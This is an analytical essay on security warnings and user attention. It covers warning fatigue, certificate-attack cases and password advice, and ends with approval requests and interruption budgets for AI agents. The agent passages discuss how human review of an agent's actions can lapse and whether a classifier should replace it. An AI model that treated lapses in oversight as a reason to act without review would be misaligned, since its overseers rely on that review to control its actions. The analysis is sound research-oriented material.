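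Redmiles and colleagues propose that websites use such estimates to recommend a precaution only to the people it would help. They present this as an alternative to Herley, but they overstate his position when they describe him as arguing that security is never better for the user. He too wanted advice to reach mainly the people at risk. They disagree with him more over whether users already choose well. If many people choose badly even when they know the odds, a recommendation could save them money, so leaving them alone isn't enough.

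### Running an unknown program for a cent

In *It's all about the Benjamins*, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2012) paid people to take a risk, whereas the bank experiment asked people to spend time to avoid one. In September 2010 they posted a task on Mechanical Turk that offered workers the chance to "get paid to do nothing". Workers had to download an unknown program and let it run for an hour. It was harmless, but they had no way to check. The researchers raised the payment each week for five weeks and let each person take part only once.

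| Payment | People who viewed the task | Share of viewers who ran the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.01 | 291 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 43% |

The researchers concluded that people will run unknown programs as long as the payment exceeds the inconvenience. The rise at 50 cents and again at a dollar fits this explanation. In a survey after the task, people who had run the program for 50 cents or a dollar rated such downloads as more dangerous than did people who had run it for less (an average of 2.92 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.43). This would be expected if people weighed the danger against the payment, because those who saw more danger would want more money.

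The lower prices are harder to explain that way. Raising the payment from one cent to ten made no difference, although it should have swayed anyone who was nearly indifferent at one cent. If cleaning up an infection takes $50 worth of time, running the program for one cent makes sense only when the chance of infection is below 1 in 5,000, even if downloading it takes no effort. People who ran it for a cent must have thought it almost certainly safe, expected little harm from an infection, or not thought about the risk.

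Ignorance can explain only some of the behavior. About 70% of survey respondents understood that running unknown programs from the internet was dangerous, yet all of them had done so. However, knowing that something is generally dangerous is different from having an estimate of the risk. The survey also didn't include anyone who had refused, so it can't show whether those people were afraid of the program or just didn't think the task was worth the trouble.

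Trust probably played a large part. Participants had to click through a consent form for a research study, which made the task look respectable, although the program came from a privately registered site and the university's website had no mention of the project. On forums where workers discuss employers, people rated the task as legitimate because it paid on time and their antivirus software didn't flag the program. Prompt payment is weak evidence that a program is safe, and so is the lack of an antivirus warning, because antivirus software mostly recognises programs that someone has already reported.

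This trust also makes the effect of payment harder to interpret. Christin and colleagues raised the payment each week instead of assigning payments at random. By the time they offered a dollar, the task had been available for a month and could have gained a reputation. The higher payments also attracted different people, with more from developed countries and more running up-to-date versions of Windows. The increase from 22% to 43% therefore doesn't measure how much the same group would respond to more money. The experiment shows that many people will take this kind of risk for very little money, but not whether they judged the risk to be low or didn't estimate it at all.

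A warning made no detectable difference to whether people ran the program either. Half of the downloads requested administrator access, which on newer versions of Windows triggered a prompt asking whether to allow it. People who saw the prompt might have dismissed it automatically, or they might have already decided to run the program and learned nothing new from being told that it requested access.

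### Two explanations for the same click

Users may dismiss the prompt automatically, which is habituation, or decide that it isn't worth reading, which is the rational neglect that Herley describes. Even a gradual decline in attention is consistent with both explanations. Each false alarm gives users more reason to expect the next one to be false, so users who carefully weigh costs and benefits would also read fewer warnings over time.

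Changing a warning's appearance, but not its accuracy or the possible loss, would help to separate calculation from habituation. Users who ignore a warning because it is nearly always wrong should ignore the redesigned version too, once they realize it is the same warning, but habituated users should look again. Raising the possible loss while keeping the appearance the same should mainly affect users who are calculating.

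Researchers have run the first kind of test several times, using "polymorphic" warnings that look different each time they appear. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed users for three weeks as they responded to permission warnings. Adherence to the standard warnings fell substantially, while adherence to the polymorphic warnings fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. Experience of false alarms can't easily explain that difference, so this is the best evidence here that habituation affects what people do as well as where they look.

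Brain scans suggest habituation starts early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a large drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centers when people saw a warning for only the second time. One earlier exposure is hardly enough to learn that a warning is usually wrong. But people may need less visual effort to recognise a familiar message, so the drop doesn't prove they have stopped considering what it says.

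In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) used brain scans and eye tracking to study attention to warnings over a five-day workweek. The researchers, quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), say that attention partly recovered overnight when no warnings appeared, but not enough to stop the decline over the week. Calculation alone wouldn't predict this recovery, because a night's rest doesn't make a warning more accurate. Four variations in the warnings' appearance were enough to sustain attention significantly better.

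People could still be weighing costs and benefits. A new design may make them think the message is new, and reading a new message once is sensible. Participants who have nothing to lose in an experiment also have good reason to dismiss its warnings, whether or not they are habituated. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Replication* by using incentives to model risk in a habituation study. A fuller test would vary both the warning's appearance and the possible loss, and compare the two effects in the same people. The bank experiment can't make this comparison because its participants made one decision per round and never faced a stream of warnings.

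The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. If users are weighing costs and benefits, designers need to make warnings more accurate or quicker to read, and changing the colors will achieve little. If users are habituated, they may not read even a more accurate warning because it looks like earlier ones, so designers also need to change its appearance or show it less often. The same ambiguity would arise if a person reviewing an AI agent's requests caught fewer harmful ones late in a long session, since the reviewer might have stopped looking or learned that the agent is nearly always right.

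## The case that warnings protect people even when most are false alarms

Attackers choose their methods partly based on how users behave, so the warnings themselves may have partly caused the low losses and the lack of correct certificate warnings that Herley observed. How much this weakens his argument depends on what attackers would do if everyone ignored the warnings.

### How attackers respond

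A simple model shows how this affects the base rate. Suppose an attacker can lure people to a fake page with a faulty certificate or to one with no encryption. The profit per visitor is

faulty certificate: (1 − h) × G − k

no encryption: (1 − n) × G − k.

G is what the attacker takes from each visitor who continues, and k is the cost of luring one visitor. A share h of visitors turn back at a certificate warning, and a share n turn back because encryption is missing. The attacker picks the more profitable page, or gives up if both would lose money.

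Let G be $10 and k be $4, and suppose that half of visitors turn back at a certificate warning but only 10% turn back when encryption is missing. An attacker then earns $1 per visitor with a faulty certificate and $5 with an unencrypted page. Attackers all choose the unencrypted page, so every certificate warning is a false alarm, but only because half of users heed these warnings. If users then ignore them, h falls to zero and an attacker earns $6 per visitor with a faulty certificate. Attackers switch to faulty certificates, and some warnings become correct.

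The same numbers also support Herley. When half of users heeded certificate warnings, attackers still robbed 90% of the people they lured, because the unencrypted page worked almost as well. If everyone ignored the warnings, that share would rise only to 100%. To stop the attacks completely, more than 60% of visitors would have to turn back from the page with the certificate warning, and more than 60% from the unencrypted page.

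Herley's defenders can add that users who weigh the time at stake will start heeding warnings again once enough of them are real. If a check takes one minute and can prevent a ten-hour loss, it is worthwhile when more than 1 in 600 warnings is real. But users who are used to ignoring warnings may not notice that more of them are now real.

Existing caution also affects Herley's phishing calculation, because his victim rate of 0.37% a year comes from a population in which some people already checked addresses. If checking takes a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year, it would have to save 61% of users from a 600-minute clean-up every year to be worthwhile, which is hard to believe. A two-second daily glance would have to save 2% of users. That is still more than five times the number who actually fell victim, but Herley's data can't rule it out. The objection therefore supports quick checks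 better than elaborate ones.

### The false Google certificate

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose certificates browsers trusted, and issued false certificates that browsers would accept. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) identified 531 of them in *Black Tulip*, a report for the Dutch government on behalf of the security firm Fox-IT. The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the network that held its certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Anyone can make an untrusted certificate far more easily, but it would have set off a warning for the victims. The intruder's effort is therefore some evidence that certificate warnings make attacks harder.

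DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one for google.com. It also kept the breach secret, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). For weeks in August, attackers used the certificate to pose as Google, mainly to people in Iran. Some browsers check with the issuing company that a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's records of these checks contained 298,140 different internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues call this count a very rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

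The false certificate had a valid signature, so it would have passed the usual checks. Chrome had an extra check: version 13 let only a very small group of certificate issuers vouch for Gmail, according to a statement quoted in a reader's comment under Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011). On 28 August, a user called "alibo", who claimed to live in Iran, posted on Google's help forum about a Chrome warning at Gmail. DigiNotar acknowledged the breach only after this post. Mozilla, Google and Microsoft then moved to stop trusting DigiNotar's certificates, as Rashid (2011) reported in eWEEK.

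Two years earlier, Herley had said there was no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved anyone. The DigiNotar case provided some evidence, but it doesn't clearly show a user benefiting from choosing to heed a warning. SiliconANGLE (2011) quotes a Google spokesman as saying that Chrome both warned the user and blocked the visit. The case therefore supports better detection and blocking more than asking people to pay attention.

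The user's attention did help other people, though. If the report spared 300,000 people an hour of trouble each, that would make up for 18 million false alarms that took a minute each. The rule for when checking is worthwhile leaves out this benefit unless H includes other people's losses. But one report was enough, and a browser could send such a report itself, so the case is a weak reason to ask millions of people to read warnings more closely.

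Most of the attack's targets also probably saw no warning. In comments on Google's post, Iranian readers complained that US sanctions prevented them from downloading or updating Chrome.

### The diversion of MyEtherWallet visitors

In the MyEtherWallet case, users could dismiss the warning, and some lost money because they did. MyEtherWallet is a website for storing and sending the cryptocurrency ether. Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* (2018) describes how attackers diverted the site's visitors for about two hours on 24 April 2018. They used false routing announcements to redirect traffic meant for some of Amazon's name servers, which translate site names into numeric addresses. The attackers' own name servers answered only queries about myetherwallet.com and sent visitors to a fake site hosted in Russia.

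The browser showed the correct web address, so checking it wouldn't have helped. According to Help Net Security's *MyEtherWallet users robbed after successful DNS hijacking attack*, a certificate warning was the only sign that anything was wrong. The fake site's certificate had the right name, but no recognised authority had signed it. Over an encrypted connection, the attack could work only if the visitor clicked past the warning. Several people did, and the attackers stole about $150,000.

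Heeding the warning would have prevented these losses. There is less evidence about people who turned back. *Cryptocurrency sites are targets*, by NS1, a company that sells name-server services, says that more cautious users saw the warning and didn't sign in, but it gives no evidence. The claim is probably right, since it would be surprising if every visitor had continued.

Nobody knows why the others clicked through. Kruse (2018), in *Another BGP Hijacking Event Highlights the Importance of MANRS and Routing Security*, compared them to the many users who click past such warnings without reading them. They may instead have read the warning and guessed that a site they knew had made a mistake with its certificate, which would have been the right guess on almost any other day.

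The attackers might have been able to avoid the warning. Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018) contrasts the case with an earlier attack on Fox-IT, the firm that had investigated DigiNotar, in which the attackers used their control of Fox-IT's name records to get a valid certificate. The MyEtherWallet attackers didn't get one, but enough people ignored the warning for the theft to succeed. In the model's terms, h was too low to deter them.

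### What the two cases do to the average

Neither case shows that certificate warnings are worth heeding on average. If each of the 180 million US adults online saw just one certificate error a year, 300,000 of those errors would have to come from real attacks to reach a break-even rate of 1 in 600. The DigiNotar attack reached about that many internet addresses, but it was exceptional, and probably few of its targets saw a warning. The MyEtherWallet attack lasted two hours and affected one site.

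The cases do show that an average over all websites is a poor guide to any particular one. At Herley's $14.50 an hour, a minute is worth about 24 cents. If a theft would cost someone $5,000 in cryptocurrency, it is worth spending a minute to heed a warning at the wallet site if more than about 1 in 20,000 such warnings is right. Someone could reasonably click past the same warning on a news site. Herley's later complaint that browsers show identical warnings in both situations is therefore consistent with heeding some of them.

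### Harm to other people

Someone who ignores a warning and installs malicious software can harm strangers, because attackers use infected computers to send spam and attack other machines. The user's own calculation leaves out this harm. Users who ran an unknown program for one cent received payment for their own risk, but the people their computers might have harmed received nothing.

The spam campaign in Herley's example wasted 1,944 hours of the recipients' time. If 10,000 infected computers had sent the messages, each would have wasted about 12 minutes of other people's time. A computer that took part in a similar campaign every week would waste about 10 hours a year, as much as Herley allows for a victim's own clean-up. Counting this harm would double H and halve the break-even rate.

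Doubling H would reverse the result only where costs and benefits were already close. The time spent reading addresses for a minute a day would still be 82 times the harm it could prevent, down from 164 times. Phishing also mostly harms the account holder and the bank, so there is less harm to strangers to add. The objection is stronger for warnings about malicious software, because one infected computer can do a lot of damage to other people while its owner notices little.

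Herley's population-wide totals can include harm to others, but including it weakens his claim that users are right to refuse. Deterrence also creates a conflict between each user's interest and everyone's. One person's click hardly changes h, so any one user can benefit from other people's caution without being careful. Better information about the risks won't solve this, since a perfectly informed user would still have no selfish reason to protect strangers.

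### Removing the causes of false alarms

People can defend warnings and still want fewer false alarms. Removing the harmless causes of a warning saves time and makes the remaining warnings more likely to be correct. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 certificate warnings, or 1 in 10,000, come from real attacks. If browser makers and website owners eliminate 95% of the false ones, about 5,000 warnings remain, and roughly 1 in 500 is correct. That is above the break-even rate of 1 in 600, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

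Better tools now help website owners avoid the expired and self-signed certificates that caused many of the false errors. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) write in *HTTPS by default* that a trusted certificate for a public site is now free and easy to get. Chromium's *Ask Before HTTP Adoption Guide* recommends a tool that generates secure settings for common web servers. It also links to a server's built-in support for ACME, a protocol for obtaining and renewing certificates automatically.

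Some causes of false alarms are harder to remove. Many home routers use the address 192.168.0.1, which refers to a different device on each network. It has no single owner, so a certificate authority can't check who controls it. Office sites with short names such as "intranet" have the same problem. Even careful operators of these private sites can't easily get a certificate that every browser will trust.

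### Chrome's warnings about unencrypted sites

Google's engineers took a similar approach to sites that don't use HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, HTTP. An attacker on the network can change an unencrypted page or send the visitor somewhere else. Chrome already labelled such pages "Not secure", but only after connecting, when the damage might already have happened. The label didn't appear at all if an unencrypted address immediately redirected to an encrypted one. In the model above, attackers take this route to avoid certificate warnings.

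In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues on Chrome's security team announced that the browser would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. The prompt had been optional since 2022. Google now considered it practical for everyone because the share of page visits using HTTPS had risen from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. That share had barely changed since, so waiting longer probably wouldn't have eliminated the remaining visits without HTTPS.

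A warning on every unencrypted visit would still have interrupted users constantly, so the engineers looked at where the visits came from. Private sites were by far the largest source. Leaving them out raised the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. An attacker has to be on the same local network to exploit private sites, so Google exempted them from the default warnings, giving up a little protection for far fewer warnings.

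Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Many used HTTP only to redirect people to an encrypted page and had never considered the issue. Other sites avoided HTTPS because browsers blocked encrypted pages from contacting unencrypted devices, such as a router the user wanted to set up. Chrome added a separate permission that lets encrypted pages reach those devices, which removed this reason to stay with HTTP.

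The engineers then tested the warnings on a small percentage of users. The median user saw fewer than one a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Google judged this acceptable. It planned to turn the warnings on in April 2026 for the more than one billion users who had chosen enhanced protection, and in October for everyone else.

Chrome 154, which warns about HTTP sites by default, came out on 22 September 2026, according to IT之家's *谷歌 Chrome 154 浏览器发布*. Google announced on 21 October that the setting was on for all users, according to ITmedia's *Chromeで「HTTPサイトにつなぐと警告」が標準に* (2026). After a user approves a site, Chrome doesn't warn about it again unless the user goes at least two weeks without visiting it. Google's early figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), show that nearly 95% of desktop users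 see no such warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. Warnings are even rarer on mobile.

These warnings take very little time. Suppose out of 100 desktop users, 95 see none in a week, four see two each and one sees five. That is 13 warnings a week, or about seven per user per year. At 10 seconds each, they take a little over a minute per user per year on average, whereas reading addresses, in Herley's example, takes a minute a day. People should also become less habituated to warnings they rarely see.

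But rare warnings aren't necessarily accurate. Chrome warns about any public site without HTTPS, whether or not anyone is attacking the connection, so nearly all of these warnings probably concern harmless visits. If a victim loses 10 hours to an attack and heeding the warning always prevents it, at least 1 warning in 3,600 would have to concern a real attack to justify spending 10 seconds on each. Thompson and colleagues say that attackers have used unencrypted connections to compromise people's devices, but they don't estimate how often. Their published test results count the warnings and not the attacks prevented, so they don't show whether the benefit outweighs the users' time, which is Herley's question. That benefit is hard to measure, because if the warnings deter attackers from using unencrypted connections, it will consist mainly of attacks that never happen.

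Counting warnings per user also leaves out the burden on website owners. In Scripting News' *Let me say this* (2026), a longtime blogger objects that moving an old site to HTTPS is much harder than people think, because everything its pages include must use HTTPS too. Historic archives may have few readers and nothing that needs protecting, but their owners have to do this work or Chrome will warn visitors away.

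## The case that the fault lies with those who issue the prompts

On this view, users ignore prompts because there are too many, and there are too many because issuers bear almost none of the burden. Google measured how many warnings about unencrypted sites each Chrome user would see before it turned them on for everyone, but most organisations that add a warning or a security rule have less reason to count, because other people spend the time dealing with it. The remedy would be to charge issuers or limit what they can ask, rather than to teach users to be more attentive.

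### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the burden of complying, the benefit to the employee, and how the employee thought compliance affected the company. The researchers concluded that managers should treat employees' willingness to comply like a financial budget. In their account, people comply up to a threshold, and compliance then declines.

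A budget of this kind links otherwise unrelated demands. Suppose an employee will put up with ten minutes of security work a day, and password rules already take eight. If the company adds a file encryption rule that takes another four, the employee will skip two minutes of security work, which may be the easiest to skip rather than the least important. Adding a useful rule can therefore make the company less secure.

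The size of the budget also varies. *Human factors* (2009), a commentary on Sasse's work, relays her point that how heavily the same burden weighs depends on the person and the time. Its own example is a worker who logs on to six machines with six passwords and has to change each one every month. Those changes alone require 72 new passwords a year.

The interviews are good evidence that effort matters to employees, but weaker evidence that all the rules draw on a shared budget of effort. Someone who weighed each rule's effort against its benefit separately could have given the same answers. To test for a shared budget, researchers could give randomly chosen employees an extra, unrelated demand and see whether they followed the old rules less. *Comply or die is dead* uses a larger set of interviews but has the same limitation. It analyses 126 employees' reasons for breaking security policies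 and identifies a perceived conflict between security and productive work, which would arise with or without a shared budget.

### Attention as a shared resource

Nobody adds up all the demands that software from dozens of companies makes on one person, as a manager could in principle do for an employee. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), Rainer Böhme and Jens Grossklags argued that every false alarm or unnecessary interaction takes attention away from everyone else who could have used it. The externality Herley described was users' lost time. Böhme and Grossklags pointed out that other issuers lose too, because a pointless message from one program makes users less likely to carefully read a useful warning from another.

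The "lump-of-attention" model, which draws on theories from the behavioral sciences, assumes that attention is scarce and that most security techniques rely on it. If prompt issuers lose nothing by using attention, they will use too much. Attention is then what economists call a commons, a resource that shrinks for others when one person uses it but that nobody can stop others from using. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) makes the same argument about attention in general and cites a comparison with air and water.

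Prompts that are worthwhile individually can be harmful together. Suppose several programs each show a user one prompt a day, and 1 prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action that would waste 10 hours of the user's time. If the user always answered correctly, each prompt would save an average of 36 seconds, before subtracting the 10 seconds it takes to read. With one program, the user catches 90% of harmful actions. Each additional program lowers the catch rate for every prompt by 10 percentage points.

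| Programs | Catch rate | Net saving per prompt | Net saving per day | Harmful actions stopped in 1,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 22.4 seconds | 22.4 seconds | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 18.8 seconds | 37.6 seconds | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 11.6 seconds | 46.4 seconds | 2.4 |
| 6 | 40% | 4.4 seconds | 26.4 seconds | 2.4 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.8 seconds | 5.6 seconds | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | −6.4 seconds | −57.6 seconds | 0.9 |

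With seven programs, each issuer can truthfully say that its prompt saves more time than it takes, but the user would be much better off with only four. The seventh prompt saves a net 0.8 seconds but reduces the saving from each of the other six by 3.6 seconds, or 21.6 seconds in total. If issuers also ignore the user's reading time, they will keep adding prompts until there are nine, which together stop no more harmful actions than a single prompt would.

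One remedy Böhme and Grossklags discuss is a Pigovian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others. In the example, the fourth prompt reduces the savings from the other three by 10.8 seconds. If every issuer had to pay the equivalent of 10.8 seconds per prompt, a fourth prompt would still be worth issuing because it saves 11.6 seconds, but a fifth would not because it would save only 8. Issuers that ignore the user's reading time would also have to pay for those 10 seconds.

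This tax preserves useful prompts only if issuers gain when a prompt prevents harm. A software company that loses nothing when a thief empties its customer's account would respond by removing useful warnings along with useless ones. The tax therefore works best when issuers also bear some of the losses.

The result also depends on how quickly the catch rate falls. If it stayed at 90% however many prompts there were, even a tenth prompt would be worth reading. The habituation experiments suggest that attention falls with repetition, but they don't give a rate for prompts from different programs. Habituation is probably stronger when the prompts look alike.

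Some issuers have some reason to limit their prompts. A browser maker controls many of the warnings its users see and may lose users if it shows too many. The same is true of a company that sells an AI agent. The commons problem should be worse where many organisations make separate demands on the same person, as websites do with their password rules.

*Improving Computer Security Dialogs* contrasts physical warnings, whose design and use the law regulates, with security dialogs, which developers often design arbitrarily. The Brookings commentary *How to measure and regulate the attention costs of consumer technology*, which discusses notifications and default settings, argues that personal "digital hygiene" falls far short of solving the problem.

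### Who pays for password advice

If issuers don't bear the costs of their demands, we would expect users to bear most of them. Murray and Malone (2019) tried to list these costs in *Costs and benefits of authentication advice*. They collected 276 pieces of advice about passwords and logging in from 21 sources and condensed them into 79 statements, including one they added. For each statement, they recorded which of nine kinds of cost it imposed, such as the user's time, the risk of forgetting a password or the organisation's computing power.

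They counted 114 costs to users and 91 to organisations. Of the 79 statements, 28 had costs only for users, 16 only for organisations and 35 for both. The higher total for users is weak evidence, because the list had six kinds of user cost and only three kinds of organisation cost. Each kind of user cost appeared 19 times on average, compared with about 30 times for each kind of organisation cost.

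The kinds of costs involved are more telling. Many of the organisations' costs were for computing power, which is cheap, and few remained once Murray and Malone excluded those. Most of the organisations' time costs also arose only once, while users often had to spend time repeatedly. Counting costs doesn't show this difference in scale. An administrator sets up a password rule once, but if following it takes each of a million customers a minute, they spend about 16,700 hours in total.

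Organisations can sometimes relieve users at little cost to themselves. Murray and Malone cite a study which found that a limit of three password attempts on a website unfairly locked out 31% of users, while a limit of ten locked out 10%. They also rated encrypting password files as very beneficial, with most of the cost falling on the organisation. Yet most of the advice they found on resisting offline guessing was for users to choose stronger passwords.

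Murray and Malone could clearly classify only 16 of the 79 statements as good or bad, because they didn't weight the costs or the attacks. They classified the statement they had added, a ban on pasting passwords, as bad. This is a weak test of their method, because they already considered the ban worthless and assigned its costs and benefits themselves. Their list supports the claim that users do much of the work, but it doesn't show that organisations issue more advice for that reason.

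### A budget for an agent's questions

Taxing every company that wants a user's attention would be difficult, but the designer of an AI agent can charge the agent for each question or limit how many it asks. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such limits, which they call interruption budgets. They also gave each question a cost:

cost = 1 + (1 − r ÷ 20) + (1 − v ÷ 10).

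Here r (0 to 20) is a score for how easy the question is to read, and v (0 to 10) is a score for how valuable it is to ask. A language model assigns both scores. A question has high value only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up. A clear, useful question with scores of 15 and 8 carries a penalty of 1.45 units. A confusing question about a price already on the product page might score 10 and 1, for a penalty of 2.4 units.

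The agent's utility for a task is then

U = R − λ × A,

where R is the task reward (the benchmark's score for how well the agent did, from 0 to 1) and A is the total cost of its questions. The weight λ is the amount of reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. It acts as a price on attention, much as a Pigovian tax would.

The main experiment tested eight language models on 382 customer-service and shopping tasks. Another model played the customer, who revealed preferences only when the agent asked. With no limit on questions, agents asked an average of 2.84 per session and scored 49.4 out of 100.

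| Limit on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The limits preserved 86–94% of the total reward, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this range makes the limits look better than they are, because agents earned much of the reward without asking anything. The last column is the fairer measure. A limit of one question cut most of the burden and about half of the benefit.

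Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much users value their attention. A limit of three prevented questions that would have added only 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the average return from asking. The limit therefore benefits users who would give up more than about 2 points to save a unit of attention, but leaves more patient users worse off.

Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention their questions took by only 16%, much less than a limit did. But one limit doesn't suit every agent. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models that ask better questions should be allowed to ask more.

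They also checked whether their measure matched human judgment. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the judgments that weren't ties, they picked the conversation with the higher score as more tiring. The value of the questions accounted for almost all of this agreement, and their length for very little, so people apparently mind pointless questions more than long ones. But the annotators were reading other people's conversations, and simulated customers don't get tired, so the experiment can't show whether a real user's answers would become less careful after many questions.

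### When an agent should stop searching and ask

With a limit, an agent must still decide when to ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks a fact and can either search for it or ask the user. For example, an agent buying supplies may need to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which might appear in earlier orders.

Let m be the chance that the records contain the fact, and s the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

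q(k) = m × s × (1 − s)^k ÷ (1 − m + m × (1 − s)^k).

If m is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 4% after four, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there.

For an agent with no other work left to do, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. After asking, the agent should keep searching whenever the user is unavailable, as long as

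q(k) × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of a search.

Like the rule for when checking is worthwhile, this one multiplies the chance of success by what success would save. Suppose answering counts as 1 unit of burden on the user, each period of delay counts as 1, and a search counts as 0.1. If the user is available half the time, the expected wait is two periods, so a successful search saves 3 units. The agent should then search until five searches have failed.

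The agent should ask immediately if the charge for interrupting the user is 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if the charge is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. An agent that faces no charge will therefore ask before it has looked anything up, even if the interruption is a serious burden on the user.

Asking early isn't always careless, though. An agent with other useful work may do better to ask at once, because the user can answer while it continues. In one of the paper's examples, the chance that the user has to answer rises from 50% to 75% under the best policy when one unit of such work is added. So the number of questions alone is a poor measure of how well an agent uses its user's attention.

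Wang and colleagues also calculate the "pairwise price of shared attention", the extra cost that two agents' tasks incur because they share one user instead of having one each. If both tasks are waiting only for an answer, the less urgent one has to wait until the user is available again. With delay costs of 4 and 1 per period and a user who is available half the time, the price is the less urgent task's delay cost of 1 multiplied by an expected wait of 2 periods, or 2 units.

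A policy that ignores this price tends to ask too often and search too little, like the issuers in the earlier example. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, a policy that included it cost 0.07% more than the best possible policy on average, and 18–31% less than three common rules. But the model assumes a central controller that knows the costs and probabilities for every task. It also assumes that the user always answers correctly, so extra questions cause delay but never worse answers.

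### Questions and requests for permission

Both papers mainly study questions that help an agent do its task, so their rules don't transfer directly to approval requests. An agent that can't ask for a shopper's preferred size can guess, which usually results in a worse purchase. If it can't ask for permission to delete files, it must either leave them alone or delete them without review. Zhang and colleagues exempt mandatory confirmations from their main budget, but confirmations the agent chooses to request count towards it.

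A good clarifying question often improves the result a little, while an approval request prevents a rare loss that may be very large. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a test on a few hundred tasks will probably include no harmful actions, and approval requests will seem to interrupt users without any benefit. A designer who used such a test to decide how often an agent may interrupt users would remove the requests even if they were worth keeping.

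An agent also can't always search for permission instead of asking the user. Old orders may show what the user prefers, but they don't necessarily authorise a new payment. If no record could supply the permission, m is zero, and under the asking rule the agent must ask every time. The designer has to decide beforehand which actions need permission, based on the likely harm.

### Prompts that shift the blame

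The argument so far rests on the assumption that issuers add too many prompts because adding them takes little effort. An issuer may also want a prompt for its own protection, so that after an accident it can say it warned the user or got approval. Such a prompt is useful to the issuer even if nobody reads it. The issuer would keep it despite evidence that it catches nothing, and might keep it despite a small charge for users' attention.

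There is some evidence that employers blame employees, but little evidence of this motive. *Comply or die is dead* reports that many organisations still punish employees who break security policies. After a breach, such an employer can blame an employee for breaking a rule, even one that hardly anyone could have followed. But an employer that sincerely believed in the rule would also punish people for breaking it.

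Neil, Sri Ramulu and colleagues (2023), in *Who Comes Up with this Stuff?*, studied issuers directly by interviewing people who write security advice. They describe the result as "advice overproduction", and their recommendations are meant to help writers as well as users. NC State's news site quotes one of the researchers, Bradley Reaves, as saying that employees shouldn't take the blame for missing "one of a thousand security rules". His remark warns against blaming employees, but it doesn't show that writers add rules in order to blame them.

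Writers may not know what to leave out. Neil and colleagues point out that the 41 experts in Redmiles and colleagues' study of web advice named, between them, 118 different pieces of advice as among the five most important for users. An organisation that consults several experts who disagree this much can easily end up with a long list, even if nobody is trying to avoid responsibility.

The legal value of a warning also varies. Regulation E protects even careless US bank customers, so a bank can't use an ignored warning to make them bear more of the loss from a theft. Companies should have a stronger motive to issue prompts where the law treats a click as consent. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies add prompts after a legal change lets them rely on users' approval, including approvals given to AI agents.

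## The case that approval requests from AI agents fail the same test

Herley argued that following security advice takes more time than the prevented harm is worth. Anthropic made a slightly different case against approval requests in August 2026, when it announced that an action classifier would replace most of them in Claude Code. It argued that the classifier stops more harmful actions than people do and takes almost none of their time. If that is right, reading the requests isn't worthwhile even where it prevents some harm. The comparison also doesn't require the base rate of harm, which Herley often lacked. Because people and the classifier would review the same actions, their catch rates and the time they take are enough to choose between them.

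### How a coding agent asks

A coding agent works in a loop in which the language model proposes an action, the program around the model carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes the next action. An approval request interrupts this loop before the action runs. Claude Code first checks the action against any rules the user or employer has set, which can allow it, forbid it or require the user's approval. Manual mode makes its usual requests only if no rule applies. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the default at the time as asking about every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

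Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use asked people to approve actions as they came up. They say a single task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of requests in Claude Code.

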